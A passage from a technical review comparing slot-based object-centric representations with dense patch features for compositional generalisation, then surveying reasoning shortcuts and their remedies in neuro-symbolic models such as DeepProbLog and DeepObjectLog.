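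All slots share the same weights and starting distribution, so any slot can hold any object, and researchers can add slots after training. Locatello and colleagues trained a model with seven slots on scenes of up to six objects, and it still separated objects well when they gave it eleven slots and scenes of up to ten objects. The model generalised to more objects, but its task was only to separate them.

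### Slots from a pretrained vision model

Slot Attention had trouble with realistic images. In *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022) tested it on scenes of scanned household objects in front of photographic backgrounds, where it found objects about as well as cutting the image into regular blocks. They suggest that a network can reduce its pixel error quickly by getting the colours roughly right, which helps it find objects only if each object has a distinct colour.

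Their system, DINOSAUR, changes what the slots have to reconstruct. It starts with DINO, a vision model trained on unlabelled photographs, which turns an image into a grid of patch vectors. Patches of the same object tend to have similar vectors even when their colours differ. DINOSAUR keeps DINO's weights fixed, applies Slot Attention to the patch vectors $h$, and trains a decoder to recover them from the slots $z$:

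$$\mathcal{L} = \|\text{Decoder}(z) - h\|^2$$

A few slots can't store every patch separately, so the model does better when each slot stores a group of similar patches, which often make up one object.

Kapl and colleagues used DINOSAURv2, which has the same design but uses the newer DINOv2. They compared its slots with DINOv2's own patch vectors, which form a dense representation, a grid with no built-in division into objects. Pretrained vision models may still link properties to objects within such a grid, so the comparison tests whether explicit slots help, not whether object information helps.

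### Three worlds with missing objects

Kapl and colleagues rendered scenes of three to six objects in the style of three existing datasets. They defined an object by its properties, for example a small cube of rusty metal.

| World | Properties | Possible objects | Objects in training (easy, medium, hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | 8 shapes, 3 sizes, 8 materials | 192 | about 154, 77, 38 |
| Super-CLEVR | 21 vehicle types, 2 sizes, 2 materials, 8 colours, 4 textures | 2,688 | about 269, 134, 27 |
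| MOVi-C | 36 everyday categories, 3 sizes | 108 | about 86, 43, 22 |

In each world, they reserved 20% of the possible objects for the test. The easy, medium and hard training sets drew on 80%, 40% and 20% of the possible objects. For Super-CLEVR they cut these shares to 10%, 5% and 1%, because new combinations were no harder than familiar ones with the larger shares. Every training set, whatever its difficulty, had 40,000 images and about 42 questions per image.

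A transformer received the question and the image representation and chose from a fixed list of answers. Kapl and colleagues trained a small version with two layers and a large one with five. DINOv2 gave the transformer 256 patch vectors per image, while DINOSAURv2 gave it seven vectors, one for each of up to six objects and one for the background. Each training step took about four times as much computation with DINOv2 as with DINOSAURv2.

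Three controls address the difference in size between the representations. The first adds a learned layer that compresses the 256 patch vectors to seven, or expands the seven slots to 256. The second replaces Slot Attention with k-means clustering of the patches. The third compares accuracy at equal computation, with longer training on the smaller representations.

### What the slots add

The table gives accuracy on the held-out objects. The last column is for the network that received the true properties, which Kapl and colleagues call the oracle.

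| Training set | Patches, small network | Change with slots | Patches, large network | Change with slots | Oracle, large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex easy | 69.5% | +7.0 | 85.4% | −2.9 | 99.2% |
| CLEVRTex medium | 58.8% | +12.3 | 70.3% | +3.0 | 97.5% |
| CLEVRTex hard | 50.0% | +5.6 | 55.4% | +0.1 | 76.2% |
| Super-CLEVR easy | 60.9% | −0.3 | 68.1% | −3.5 | 93.3% |
| Super-CLEVR medium | 57.0% | +1.6 | 63.0% | −2.2 | 91.6% |
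| Super-CLEVR hard | 49.7% | +1.2 | 51.7% | +0.4 | 67.0% |
| MOVi-C easy | 57.5% | +1.0 | 60.0% | −0.8 | 96.3% |
| MOVi-C medium | 53.6% | +1.1 | 56.0% | −0.4 | 84.2% |
| MOVi-C hard | 51.4% | +1.6 | 54.0% | 0.0 | 78.8% |

Slots clearly help the small network on CLEVRTex and help it a little elsewhere, but most of the benefit disappears with the large network. Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots are better for harder generalisation, but with the large network the hard splits are closer to a tie. When they repeated the experiment with SigLIP2, a vision model trained on captioned images, the large network did better with patches than with slots at all three levels of Super-CLEVR, including the hard one (54.3% against 53.5%).

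The hard splits also make a difference between the two representations difficult to detect. A network given only the question scored between 41% and 49% on these tests. On hard MOVi-C, both representations scored only six points higher than this network.

On CLEVRTex, slots also raised the small network's accuracy on familiar objects, by 5.1, 6.3 and 2.8 points, so at least half of each gain in the table looks like a general improvement in answering questions. The rest is a modest advantage specific to unfamiliar objects.

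The compressed patches are the best matched control, since they give the answering network the same number of vectors as the slots. On CLEVRTex, they scored 8 to 17 points below the slots with the small network and 2 to 5 points below with the large one, so the slots' advantage isn't just having fewer vectors to process. But the slot model had already trained for 300,000 steps on images from the same world, while the compressing layer learned only from the questions. Some of the gap could therefore come from the extra training and not from the division into objects. Kapl and colleagues tried giving a similar layer that earlier training and got poor results, which they think may reflect a lack of tuning.

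Using seven slots puts the slot representation at a disadvantage. With eleven slots, the large network scored 85.7% on easy CLEVRTex, just above the 85.4% it scored with patches. Adding layers to the answering network didn't help either representation.

Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues (2025) had already found that the benefit depends on the size of the answering network. In *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering*, they trained 684 answering networks on 15 kinds of image representation and tested them in distribution. With two layers, DINOv2's patches did worse than DINOSAURv2's slots on CLEVRTex, on a set of flat shapes, and on GQA, a set of questions about photographs. With five or more layers, the patches almost caught up. On GQA with 15 layers, the patches scored 51.3% and the slots 51.1%, while a network without the image scored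 40.6%. The team attributes this to the patches containing the relevant information less explicitly, so that a network needs more layers to extract it.

They also found that a model can separate objects badly and still support good answers. The slot model STEVE had poor masks and the worst reconstructions of the slot models on CLEVRTex, but the second-best accuracy on questions. Good answers were instead correlated with how accurately a small network could read each object's properties from the representation, a measure much like a probe score.

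The amount of training data matters in a similar way to the number of layers. Kapl and colleagues found that with the small network, slots did better than patches at every sample size on easy MOVi-C. With the large network, patches did better only when trained on the full 40,000 images. Variety in the training data helped both slots and patches more than quantity did. In nearly every case, training on 16,384 images from the easy set matched or beat training on all 40,000 from the medium set. This agrees with the argument that extra copies of the same red cubes and blue spheres don't rule out any wrong rules.

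### Perfect object properties and wrong answers

The oracle is the most informative part of the experiment. On familiar objects in CLEVRTex, it answered at least 99.6% of questions correctly at all three levels. On new objects, its accuracy stayed close to that after easy or medium training but fell to 76.2% after hard training. Its accuracy was also below 80% on the hard splits of the other two worlds.

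The oracle received the correct properties for every object in the test, so the fall must come from how the answering network uses them, not from perception. The network may have learned to infer some properties from others. The hard CLEVRTex set has about 38 objects and 24 combinations of shape and size, so a typical combination appears in only one or two materials. If every small cube in training is rusty metal, a network can use "small cube" as a sign of rusty metal. It then goes wrong on a small cube of blue denim, even though its input includes "blue denim". Super-CLEVR has only about 27 training objects for 21 types of vehicle, so the type almost determines the colour. Kapl and colleagues didn't examine which rules the oracle learned, but rules of this kind would explain the result.

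MOVi-C's hard split has about 22 training objects, which can cover at most about 22 of the dataset's 36 categories. The split is truly compositional only if all the held-out objects belong to categories that also appear in the training set.

The oracle's results show that correct grounding is not enough for generalisation to new combinations, at least for an ordinary transformer trained in the ordinary way. They don't show that grounding is unimportant, since with varied training data the oracle answered 99.2% of questions on new CLEVRTex objects correctly, compared with 88.0% for the best learned representation, SigLIP2's patches. A different answering network might also use the same properties better. For example, OCRA can only compare objects, which prevented it from learning some wrong rules in the pattern puzzles, and nobody has tried an equivalent restriction on the oracle.

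After medium training on CLEVRTex, the large network's accuracy with slots fell from 89.9% on familiar objects to 73.3% on new ones, while accuracy with the oracle fell only from 99.7% to 97.5%. Better information about the objects would therefore have avoided most of the loss. After hard training, accuracy fell by 34.7 points with slots and 23.4 points with the oracle, so a large loss would probably remain even with perfect slots. The loss from inaccurate slots and the remaining loss may not simply add up, because inaccurate slots could make a network rely more on correlations between properties.

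Kapl and colleagues didn't test whether the slots still encode the right properties when an object is new. Two other studies come closer to testing this.

### One strange object in a familiar scene

In *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* (2022), Dittadi, Papa and colleagues trained four kinds of slot model, including Slot Attention, on five sets of simple synthetic scenes. They also trained small networks to read each object's properties from its slot. In some scenes, they then altered a single object, for instance by giving it a random colour or repainting it in the style of Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*. In others, they altered the whole scene by covering part of it with a grey square, cropping it or adding objects.

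When only one object changed, the models usually still separated the objects, and readings for the unchanged objects stayed about as accurate. Readings for the changed object often became much less accurate. The team had excluded the altered property from these measurements, so a new colour made the object's other properties, such as its shape or position, harder to read.

They then retrained the reading networks on the altered scenes, but this brought no significant improvement. This suggests that the slot had lost information, because retraining should have helped if the slot had only encoded the same information differently. The reading networks ranged from linear models to networks with three hidden layers, so lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation.

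Changes to the whole scene had less predictable effects. Covering part of the image or adding objects barely affected how well the models separated objects, but cropping often made separation much worse. Predictions of object properties became less accurate in many cases, and retraining recovered only a little of the lost accuracy.

These models are much older than DINOSAURv2, and the altered objects had new values of a property rather than new combinations of familiar values. Still, the experiment shows that slots are good at confining the damage from an unfamiliar object to that object. This is less useful than generalisation, because people may want to ask about the unfamiliar object.

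### New colours and new rotations

In *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024), Montero, Bowers and Malhotra trained Slot Attention to reconstruct images of single objects, holding out a range of new combinations of familiar property values. In one test, the training images showed pills in only half of the colours and other shapes in all of them. The model reconstructed pills in the missing colours with an average error of 9.8, and reconstructions with errors below about 20 tend to look perfect. An autoencoder without slots had an error of 180.3.

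The model had more trouble with rotations. Montero and colleagues left out half of the rotations of a heart while keeping the full range for other shapes. The model seemed to recognise the shape and its angle, but it drew the heart badly. They proposed that the training images lacked a local feature the decoder needed. No other shape in the dataset has the small dip at the top of a heart, so the decoder has to draw the dip at an angle it has never drawn, whereas giving a familiar shape a new colour doesn't require a new outline.

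To test this idea, they built a dataset from the twelve pentominoes, shapes made of five equal squares. Their outlines consist only of straight lines and right angles, so if a T-shaped piece never appears rotated beyond 180 degrees in training, other pieces still show lines and corners at those angles. The team held out half of the rotations for four of the twelve shapes and used a simplified model with a single slot that ignores the background. The model now drew the held-out rotations well, with an error of 2.2, compared with 10.6 for the autoencoder without slots. It could also draw three shapes it had never seen.

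The slot held enough information to redraw a shape in a new combination, such as a T at a new angle, but it didn't encode the shape in a stable way. When Montero and colleagues trained a classifier to name the shape from the slot, it was right 97.7% of the time on familiar combinations and 49.9% on held-out ones. A network that answers questions from slots needs a rule for recognising shapes that carries over to new combinations, so this is a plausible reason for some of the losses with slots in Kapl and colleagues' experiment. The evidence is limited, because the images had one object each and most of the tests used a single training run.

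### When slots provably generalise

Some slot models come with a guarantee. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, proved that an autoencoder with slots will correctly represent new combinations of familiar objects if several conditions hold. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns an image into slots, and a decoder, which turns the slots back into an image. In plain terms, the conditions are:

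- The training images show every state that each object can be in, though not every combination of objects.
- Each pixel depends on at most one object, so objects can't hide one another, and the pixels of one object share information.
- The decoder draws each slot separately and adds up the results. On the training images, each pixel it draws also depends on at most one slot.
- The autoencoder reconstructs the training images perfectly, and its encoder also recovers the right slots from images that the decoder draws from new combinations of slots.

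The third condition has a simple form, in which $\varphi_k$ draws slot $z_k$:

$$\hat{f}(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \varphi_k(z_k)$$

Suppose the training images include red squares and blue triangles, but never in the same image. The decoder has learned to draw each of them from its own slot. Drawing one doesn't depend on the other, so adding the two drawings gives a correct image of both. But the encoder has never received such an image, and ordinary training doesn't force it to divide the image into the right slots.

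Wiedemer and colleagues solve this by having the model practise on its own drawings. They encode two training images, mix their slots into a new set $z'$, draw the result and encode the drawing again. A penalty grows with the difference between the slots that went in and the slots that came out:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\hat{g}(\hat{f}(z')) - z'\big\|^2$$

Here $\hat{g}$ is the encoder. The penalty needs no images of the new combinations, because the decoder makes them.

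Standard Slot Attention does not meet the third condition. It applies a softmax to the masks so that they add up to 1 at every pixel, which makes how each slot is drawn depend on the others. DINOSAUR's simpler decoder does the same. Ordinary training also doesn't use recombined slots, and the slots' random starting values make it hard for an encoder to return the same slots twice. Real scenes do not meet the second condition because objects overlap and cast shadows on one another.

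Wiedemer and colleagues repaired the model's faults one at a time, using images of two flat shapes that never overlapped. They scored how well the slots matched the true objects and how well the model reconstructed the image, with 1 as a perfect score. On familiar combinations, every version scored 0.99 on both. On new combinations, the versions differed:

| Version of Slot Attention | Match between slots and objects | Reconstruction |
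|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Masks that don't depend on other slots | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| The same, with practice on recombined slots | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, with fixed starting values for the slots | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Changing the decoder alone made almost no difference. Training on recombined slots produced most of the improvement in how well the slots matched the objects, but most of the improvement in reconstruction came only when the team also fixed the starting values. Slots in the architecture were therefore not enough, even in this very simple world.

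Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, relax the second condition by allowing limited interactions between slots, such as those between an object and its background. They also explain why the encoder is the harder half. Designers can build the required structure into a decoder directly. In the simplest case, it means that changing one slot never alters the effect of changing another:

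$$\frac{\partial^2 \hat{f}}{\partial z_k\, \partial z_l} = 0 \quad \text{for } k \neq l$$

The corresponding rule for an encoder depends on the shape of the set of possible images, including those missing from training. Designers don't know that shape, so they can't build in the rule. In experiments on photorealistic synthetic images, encoders trained from scratch without a decoder to invert often failed on new combinations and needed large-scale pretraining to improve. Models that inverted a decoder improved without extra data, either by training on recombined slots or by searching for the slots that best reconstruct a given image. The slots and patches that Kapl and colleagues compared both come straight from an encoder, so neither benefits from inverting a decoder.

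The theorem also covers a different kind of novelty from the one in their benchmark. It assumes that every state of each object appeared in training, and a state includes the object's shape, size and material together. The theorem therefore covers a new pairing of a red square and a blue triangle if each appeared in training, but not a blue cube if all the training cubes were red. Treating shape and colour as separate slots wouldn't help, because both affect the same pixels. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) notes that separate slots allow new arrangements of objects, and that a format common to all slots lets a network apply what it learned about one object to another. It adds that separating the properties within each slot may also be desirable, but that Slot Attention doesn't enforce this.

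Even a theorem that covered new combinations of properties would guarantee only correct slots, not correct answers. The oracle had the correct properties for every object but got almost a quarter of the questions wrong on the hard CLEVRTex split.

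## Digit puzzles solved with logical rules

Kapl and colleagues' oracle received every object's true properties but still answered many questions about new objects wrongly, because it had to learn how to use those properties. Neuro-symbolic models avoid this problem because people write their rules. A neural network identifies the concepts in an image, such as digits, and a fixed logical program derives the answer from them. If the network identifies the concepts in an unfamiliar image correctly, the answer will be right. Identifying the concepts is the weak point, because these models usually train only on final answers.

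### Learning digits from their sums

The standard example is MNIST-Addition, named after a large collection of handwritten digits. The model receives images of two digits, and its only training label is their sum. In DeepProbLog, a language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, the network gives a probability to every combination of concepts $c$ in the image $x$. The program $K$ then adds up the probabilities of the combinations that produce the label $y$:

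$$p(y \mid x; K) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid c; K)\, p(c \mid x)$$

Suppose a network gives the first digit a 90% chance of being a 2 and a 10% chance of being a 7, and the second an 80% chance of being a 3 and a 20% chance of being an 8. A sum of 5 then has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A sum of 10 can come from 2 + 8 or 7 + 3, so it has probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. If the sum is labelled 5, training raises the probability the network gives to pairs of digits that add up to 5, so it can learn to read digits that nobody has labelled individually.

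Two of the four kinds of evidence take almost no work to obtain in such a model. The concepts are explicit outputs, so researchers don't need a probe to find them. The image affects the answer only through the concepts, so changing a concept changes the answer exactly as the rules dictate. But neither fact shows that the output labelled "3" responds to images of 3s.

### Right sums from wrong digits

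Suppose the training data contain only two pairs of digits, 2 and 3, labelled 5, and 4 and 5, labelled 9. A network could read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. Every digit would be wrong, but 4 + 1 = 5 and 3 + 6 = 9, so both sums would match their labels.

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2026), review the theory of such reasoning shortcuts. Let $g$ be the true concepts in an image, $\alpha(g)$ the concepts that the network outputs, and $\beta$ the rules that turn concepts into a label. A reasoning shortcut is a map $\alpha$ that is wrong for at least one combination of concepts but satisfies

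$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data.}$$

The definition includes maps that are right on every training combination and wrong only on new ones, as well as maps that are wrong throughout training. When each combination of true concepts always produces the same output, the shortcuts can be counted:

$$N = \sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbf{1}\big[\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every training } g\big] - 1$$

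Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of maps that the network can learn, and subtracting 1 removes the correct map. If $N$ is zero, a model that fits unlimited training data perfectly must name every concept correctly. The theorem assumes that the image determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label. It also assumes that a model can't give a label higher probability by spreading probability across concepts that imply different labels. DeepProbLog satisfies this second assumption.

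The formula shows that the number of shortcuts can be reduced by changing the rules, varying the training data more, restricting the network further, or adding a training objective that some of the wrong maps fail. In the example above, two more pairs are enough. If 5 and 5 have the label 10, the network must read 5 correctly, and the label 9 then forces it to read 4 correctly. If 3 and 5 have the label 8, it must also read 3 correctly, and therefore 2.

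### XOR and AND

More training data doesn't always prevent shortcuts. Suppose each of two images shows a 0 or a 1, and the label is their XOR, which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. Even if the training data include all four combinations, a network that reads both images together can confuse 00 with 11, and 01 with 10, without changing any label. So 2² × 2² = 16 maps fit the data, and 15 of them are shortcuts.

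If one network reads each image separately, only one shortcut remains, which is to read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. No amount of data labelled with XOR can rule it out. But the same network can fail as soon as the rule changes, for example to AND, which is 1 only if both digits are 1:

| True digits | Digits the network reads | XOR: correct label | XOR: network's label | AND: correct label | AND: network's label |
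|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The network is right on all four inputs under XOR but on only two under AND. A shortcut causes no errors under a new rule $\beta'$ if $\beta'(\alpha(g)) = \beta'(g)$ for every test input, so whether a misnamed concept transfers depends on the new rule.

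The network that swaps 0 and 1 still has object-level grounding, since each output reliably follows one digit. A probe would recover both digits perfectly, and one labelled image would show that the names are swapped. Other shortcuts destroy information. For example, a network that reads both images together could output 0, 0 whenever the digits match and 0, 1 whenever they differ. Its output would be the same for 0, 0 and 1, 1, so no renaming could recover the distinction. Yet under AND it would always answer 0, which is right for three of the four inputs, while the network that swaps the names would be right for only two. A score on a single new rule can therefore be a poor guide to how much information a model has about the objects.

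### Symmetries in the rules

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, trace shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints that the training labels impose. In their example, a network has to match four kinds of image to the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, using each digit once. The labels reveal only that the first and fourth add up to 3 and that the second and third do too. One pair must be 0 and 3 and the other 1 and 2, but either pair can be either, and each can be in either order. That gives eight valid matchings, seven of them shortcuts. Revealing that the second image is a 1 leaves two. (The paper gives the number as four, which is right only if different images may share a digit.)

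Takemura and colleagues prove that a task can be free of shortcuts only if swapping two digits never turns one valid matching into another. This condition is not sufficient, because a symmetry can involve more than two digits. An example is a cycle of three images where the labels specify only that each digit is one more than the last and that 0 follows 2. Swapping any two digits breaks a constraint, but moving every digit one step round the cycle breaks none.

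They also give an algorithm that checks whether a set of constraints has exactly one solution, and another that adds constraints until only one solution remains. Checking is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The check needs only the rules and a list of the training combinations, so designers can run it before training.

For models that read every object with the same network, Marconato and colleagues describe a simpler test, due to Wang, Tsamoura and Roth. It asks whether two copies of one digit always give a different label from two copies of another. Addition passes, since 0 + 0 = 0 and 1 + 1 = 2. XOR fails, since both pairs give 0. If a task with $k$ objects passes, the rate of concept errors $R_C$ is limited by the rate of label errors $R_Y$:

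$$R_C \le O\big(R_Y^{1/k}\big)$$

This guarantee is weak because of the root. With two digits, a label error of 1% is compatible with a digit error of around 10%, up to a constant factor. The training data also need to contain the doubles, because those cases expose a misread digit.

### Pedestrians and red lights

BDD-OIA is a set of dashcam images with labels for what the driver should do. In a simplified version, the rule is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Three of the four combinations of these two concepts mean "stop" and one means "go", so a network that reads the whole image has 3³ × 1 − 1 = 26 shortcuts. For example, it could call every pedestrian a red light and still always choose the right action. Marconato and colleagues report that trained models confuse the two while choosing actions accurately, and are usually very confident about the wrong concepts.

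The confusion becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network with other rules. For example, a self-driving ambulance may be allowed to cross a red light in an emergency. If its network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance could drive on under the new rule when people are in the road.

In the XOR task, reading each image separately cut the number of shortcuts from 15 to one, and slots could do the same for objects within a single image. This is an argument for object structure, because separating objects removes every shortcut that mixes up the properties of different objects. But a model with a perfect slot for each pedestrian and each traffic light could still give a whole category the wrong name, such as by calling all the pedestrians red lights.

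Adding a rule that a light can't be red and green at once can help. An image of a pedestrian in front of a green light then rules out reading the pedestrian as a red light. This works only if the training set contains such images.

### What a few labels repair

Marconato and colleagues also collect results on which remedies prevented every shortcut. Kandinsky patterns and CLEVR are sets of synthetic scenes of simple objects.

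| Remedy | Needs extra labels | Digit sums | Kandinsky patterns | CLEVR | Driving scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for the concepts | yes | all prevented | all prevented | all prevented | some remained |
| Prototypes (a few labelled examples per concept) | yes | all prevented | all prevented | all prevented | some remained |
| Training on several tasks at once | yes | all prevented | untested | untested | untested |
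| Redrawing the image from the concepts | no | all prevented | untested | untested | untested |
| Processing each object separately | no | untested | some remained | untested | untested |
| Spreading predictions evenly over concepts | no | untested | untested | untested | some remained |

Two of the entries for digit sums are overstated as general claims. Redrawing the image rules out maps that merge two digits, since a decoder can't tell which of them to draw. It doesn't rule out reading 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6, because each digit still has its own code. Training on several tasks can also leave a wrong reading. Swapping 2 with 3 and 4 with 5 changes neither the sums nor the products of the pairs 2, 3 and 4, 5, although the review says that predicting both leaves only the correct reading.

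Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy, but it can take a lot of work. In the worst case, a flexible network needs labels for every combination of concepts, because it can fit the labelled combinations and still get the rest wrong. One way to reduce this work is to train five to ten networks to predict the task labels well but differ in their concepts. Where the networks disagree about a concept, the rules don't determine it, so people can focus their labelling there.

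Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, need far fewer labels. Their network turns each image into a vector $f(x)$. The prototype $\mu_c$ of a concept is the average vector of its labelled examples, and the network judges a new image by its distance to each prototype:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\|f(x) - \mu_c\|^2}}{\sum_{c'} e^{-\|f(x) - \mu_{c'}\|^2}}$$

Each training step on an unlabelled image then depends on both the rules and the labelled examples the image resembles. With one labelled example per concept, the F1 score for concepts (a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses) rose from 4% to 96% on the MNIST-EvenOdd task, and from 25% to 94% on a task with Kandinsky patterns. Random guessing among ten digits would score about 10%, so the 4% suggests that the original model had misnamed the digits systematically.

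MNIST-EvenOdd tests new combinations of digits. In training, both digits are even or both are odd, while every test pair has one of each. The training labels never connect the even digits with the odd ones, so a network can misread the two groups in unrelated ways. Andolfi and Giunchiglia illustrate the problem with a small example in which the only training pairs are 0, 6 and 2, 8. A network can read both 0 and 6 as 3, and both 2 and 8 as 5. For the new pair 0, 2 it would then answer 3 + 5 = 8.

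*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) combines prototypes with a different training method, which searches among the digit combinations that fit each label. Digit accuracy on MNIST-EvenOdd was 96%, compared with 27% for a similar search without prototypes. The addition rule works for every pair of digits, so 96% accuracy on digits would give about 92% accuracy on sums if errors on the two digits are independent.

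They also used 4×4 Sudoku boards of handwritten digits, labelled only as valid or invalid. Renaming the digits never makes a valid board invalid, so all 24 ways of naming four digits fit any number of labelled boards. Unsurprisingly, the search without prototypes got only 32% of digits right, compared with 25% expected from guessing. With one labelled image per digit, accuracy was 99%. These comparisons show that a few labels can be enough to identify which digit is which, but not that prototypes are the best way to use those labels. Testing that would require a control that receives the same labelled images as ordinary training examples.

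Andolfi and Giunchiglia report a significant improvement on driving scenes, but Marconato and colleagues' table shows that some shortcuts remained. Prototypes work only if images of the same concept end up close together, and pedestrians in traffic vary much more than handwritten 3s.

### Correct digits and unsolved puzzles

All these remedies assume that the rules are known. If a model has to learn them too, it can get both the concepts and the rules wrong in ways that cancel out. Marconato and colleagues describe a model that learns to tell whether the sum of two digits is odd. It reads every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, then subtracts the second from the first. This gives the right answer for every pair except an even digit followed by an odd one, for which it gives −1. If the training data has no such pairs, the model fits it perfectly but fails when it is later given one.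 Labels for the concepts wouldn't necessarily fix this, because they don't determine the rule.

In *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, Shahid and Rothe (2026) tested whether correct concepts are enough. They made images of logic puzzles like Sudoku and trained models based on Logic Tensor Networks, which turn logical rules into a score between 0 and 1 that training can raise. Their "grounding-only" model goes from the image to the finished solution in one step. Their own model, the Iterative Logic Tensor Network, takes several steps. It keeps a grid of probabilities for the digit in each cell, and at each step it measures how far the grid breaks the rules and adjusts the probabilities to reduce the violations. A small network determines when to stop.

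Both models recognised the digits used in training with about 95% accuracy. Shahid and Rothe then tested them on three kinds of new puzzle:

| What is new in the test | "Grounding-only" model | Iterative model |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 5–9, after training on 0–4 | 4 of 50 solved | 31 of 50 solved |
| Arithmetic rules | 22% | 52% |
| Hard puzzles that need longer chains of inference | 4% | 36% |

With 50 puzzles per test, the choice of puzzles is unlikely to explain gaps this large. But the paper reports no repeated training runs, so some of the difference could be due to chance in training.

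Shahid and Rothe conclude that grounding is necessary for generalising to new combinations but not sufficient, and that reasoning needs a training objective of its own. The experiment doesn't separate those two factors. The "grounding-only" model never trained on naming digits alone. Its training target was the complete solution $Y$, which requires it to fill in the empty cells as well as read the clues. The iterative model trained on the same target, applied to its grid $P^{(t)}$ after each of $T$ steps:

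$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,T-t}\, \text{CrossEntropy}\big(P^{(t)}, Y\big)$$

The constant $\gamma$ was 0.98, so early steps counted slightly less than late ones. The loss does not describe a correct line of reasoning. Besides whether they apply the loss at every step, the models differ in how much computation they do and whether they can keep correcting their predictions with the rules. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 would train the same iterative network on its last step alone. If it did equally well, the benefit would come from the architecture rather than the training signal.

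The test with unseen digits provides little evidence about whether good grounding is enough, because neither model had it. Both misnamed almost all of the digits from 5 to 9. Shahid and Rothe explain that the iterative model represented images of different new digits differently enough to tell them apart, which is all that "no repeats" requires. As with the valid and invalid boards, the rule doesn't depend on the digits' names. The result is evidence that a model can apply a familiar rule to objects it can't name, but if grounding means naming digits correctly, it doesn't support the claim that grounding is necessary.

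The other two tests are more relevant because they kept the familiar digits. Even there, 95% accuracy in reading digits is less impressive than it sounds, because if errors are independent, all the clues in a ten-clue puzzle are read correctly only about 60% of the time. In the arithmetic test, the iterative model also received the new rules as part of its inference step, but the paper doesn't explain how the one-step model received them.

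A third model received the true digits as symbols and trained only on the iterative reasoning. Despite this apparent advantage, it solved an average of eight fewer puzzles out of 50 than the model that worked from images. It also scored 0.45 for satisfying the constraints, compared with the image model's 0.76. Shahid and Rothe suggest that coping with uncertain images makes the reasoning more robust. This result can't show that grounding is necessary, because the weaker model was the one with perfect symbols. Kapl and colleagues' oracle, which always had the correct properties, is better evidence that grounding is insufficient.

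### Finding objects with the help of the rules

Most of the models described so far received each digit as a separate image or in a known cell. *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (Colamonaco, Debot and Marra, 2025) introduces DeepObjectLog, which instead receives one image with up to three digits in unknown positions. The only label is the sum of the digits.

A version of Slot Attention first proposes a fixed number of slots. For each slot $s_i$, one small network estimates the probability $\beta_i$ that it contains an object, and another gives a probability for each digit. A logical program then sums over every possible combination of real objects $o$ and digits $c$:

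$$p(y \mid s, \beta) = \sum_{o,\,c} p(y \mid o, c) \prod_i p(o_i \mid \beta_i)\, p(c_i \mid s_i, \beta_i)$$

Every part of this formula is differentiable, so an error in the sum sends a training signal back through the program to the slots. For example, if the label is 9, the program excludes any reading with two 9s. The model also has to redraw the image from its slots, so it is penalised for missing a 0 even though a 0 doesn't affect the sum.

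Colamonaco and colleagues trained the model on 75% of the digit combinations and tested it on the rest, and then on images with four or five digits. The controls lacked the slots, the logic or both:

| Model | Slots | Logic | Familiar combinations | New combinations | Four digits | Five digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | no | no | 79.9% | 3.4% | 22.2% | 13.2% |
| Simple classifier on the same kind of slots | yes | no | 98.9% | 18.3% | 37.5% | 12.0% |
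| Transformer on the same kind of slots | yes | no | 95.2% | 52.3% | 50.1% | 18.4% |
| Same logic on a convolutional network | no | yes | 90.7% | 35.8% | not applicable | not applicable |
| DeepObjectLog | yes | yes | 94.3% | 90.0% | 69.7% | 44.1% |

This is one of the clearest results in favour of object structure. Adding slots to the logic raised accuracy on new combinations from 35.8% to 90.0% and hardly changed accuracy on familiar ones. Slots without the logic did much worse, although their accuracy depended heavily on the answering network and was 52.3% with a transformer.

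The controls aren't perfectly matched, though. The model with logic but no slots used separate classifiers for the first, second and third digit, so what one learned about 7s didn't help the others. DeepObjectLog applies the same classifier to every slot, and some of its advantage may come from this sharing rather than from dividing the image into objects. The models without logic had to learn addition from examples, and they trained for 100 passes through the data, while the models with logic trained for 400.

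The benefit was also less reliable when the number of objects changed. After training on images with zero, one or three digits, DeepObjectLog scored 62.3% on images with two, with a standard deviation of 19.4 points across training runs. The model with logic but no slots scored 33.3%.

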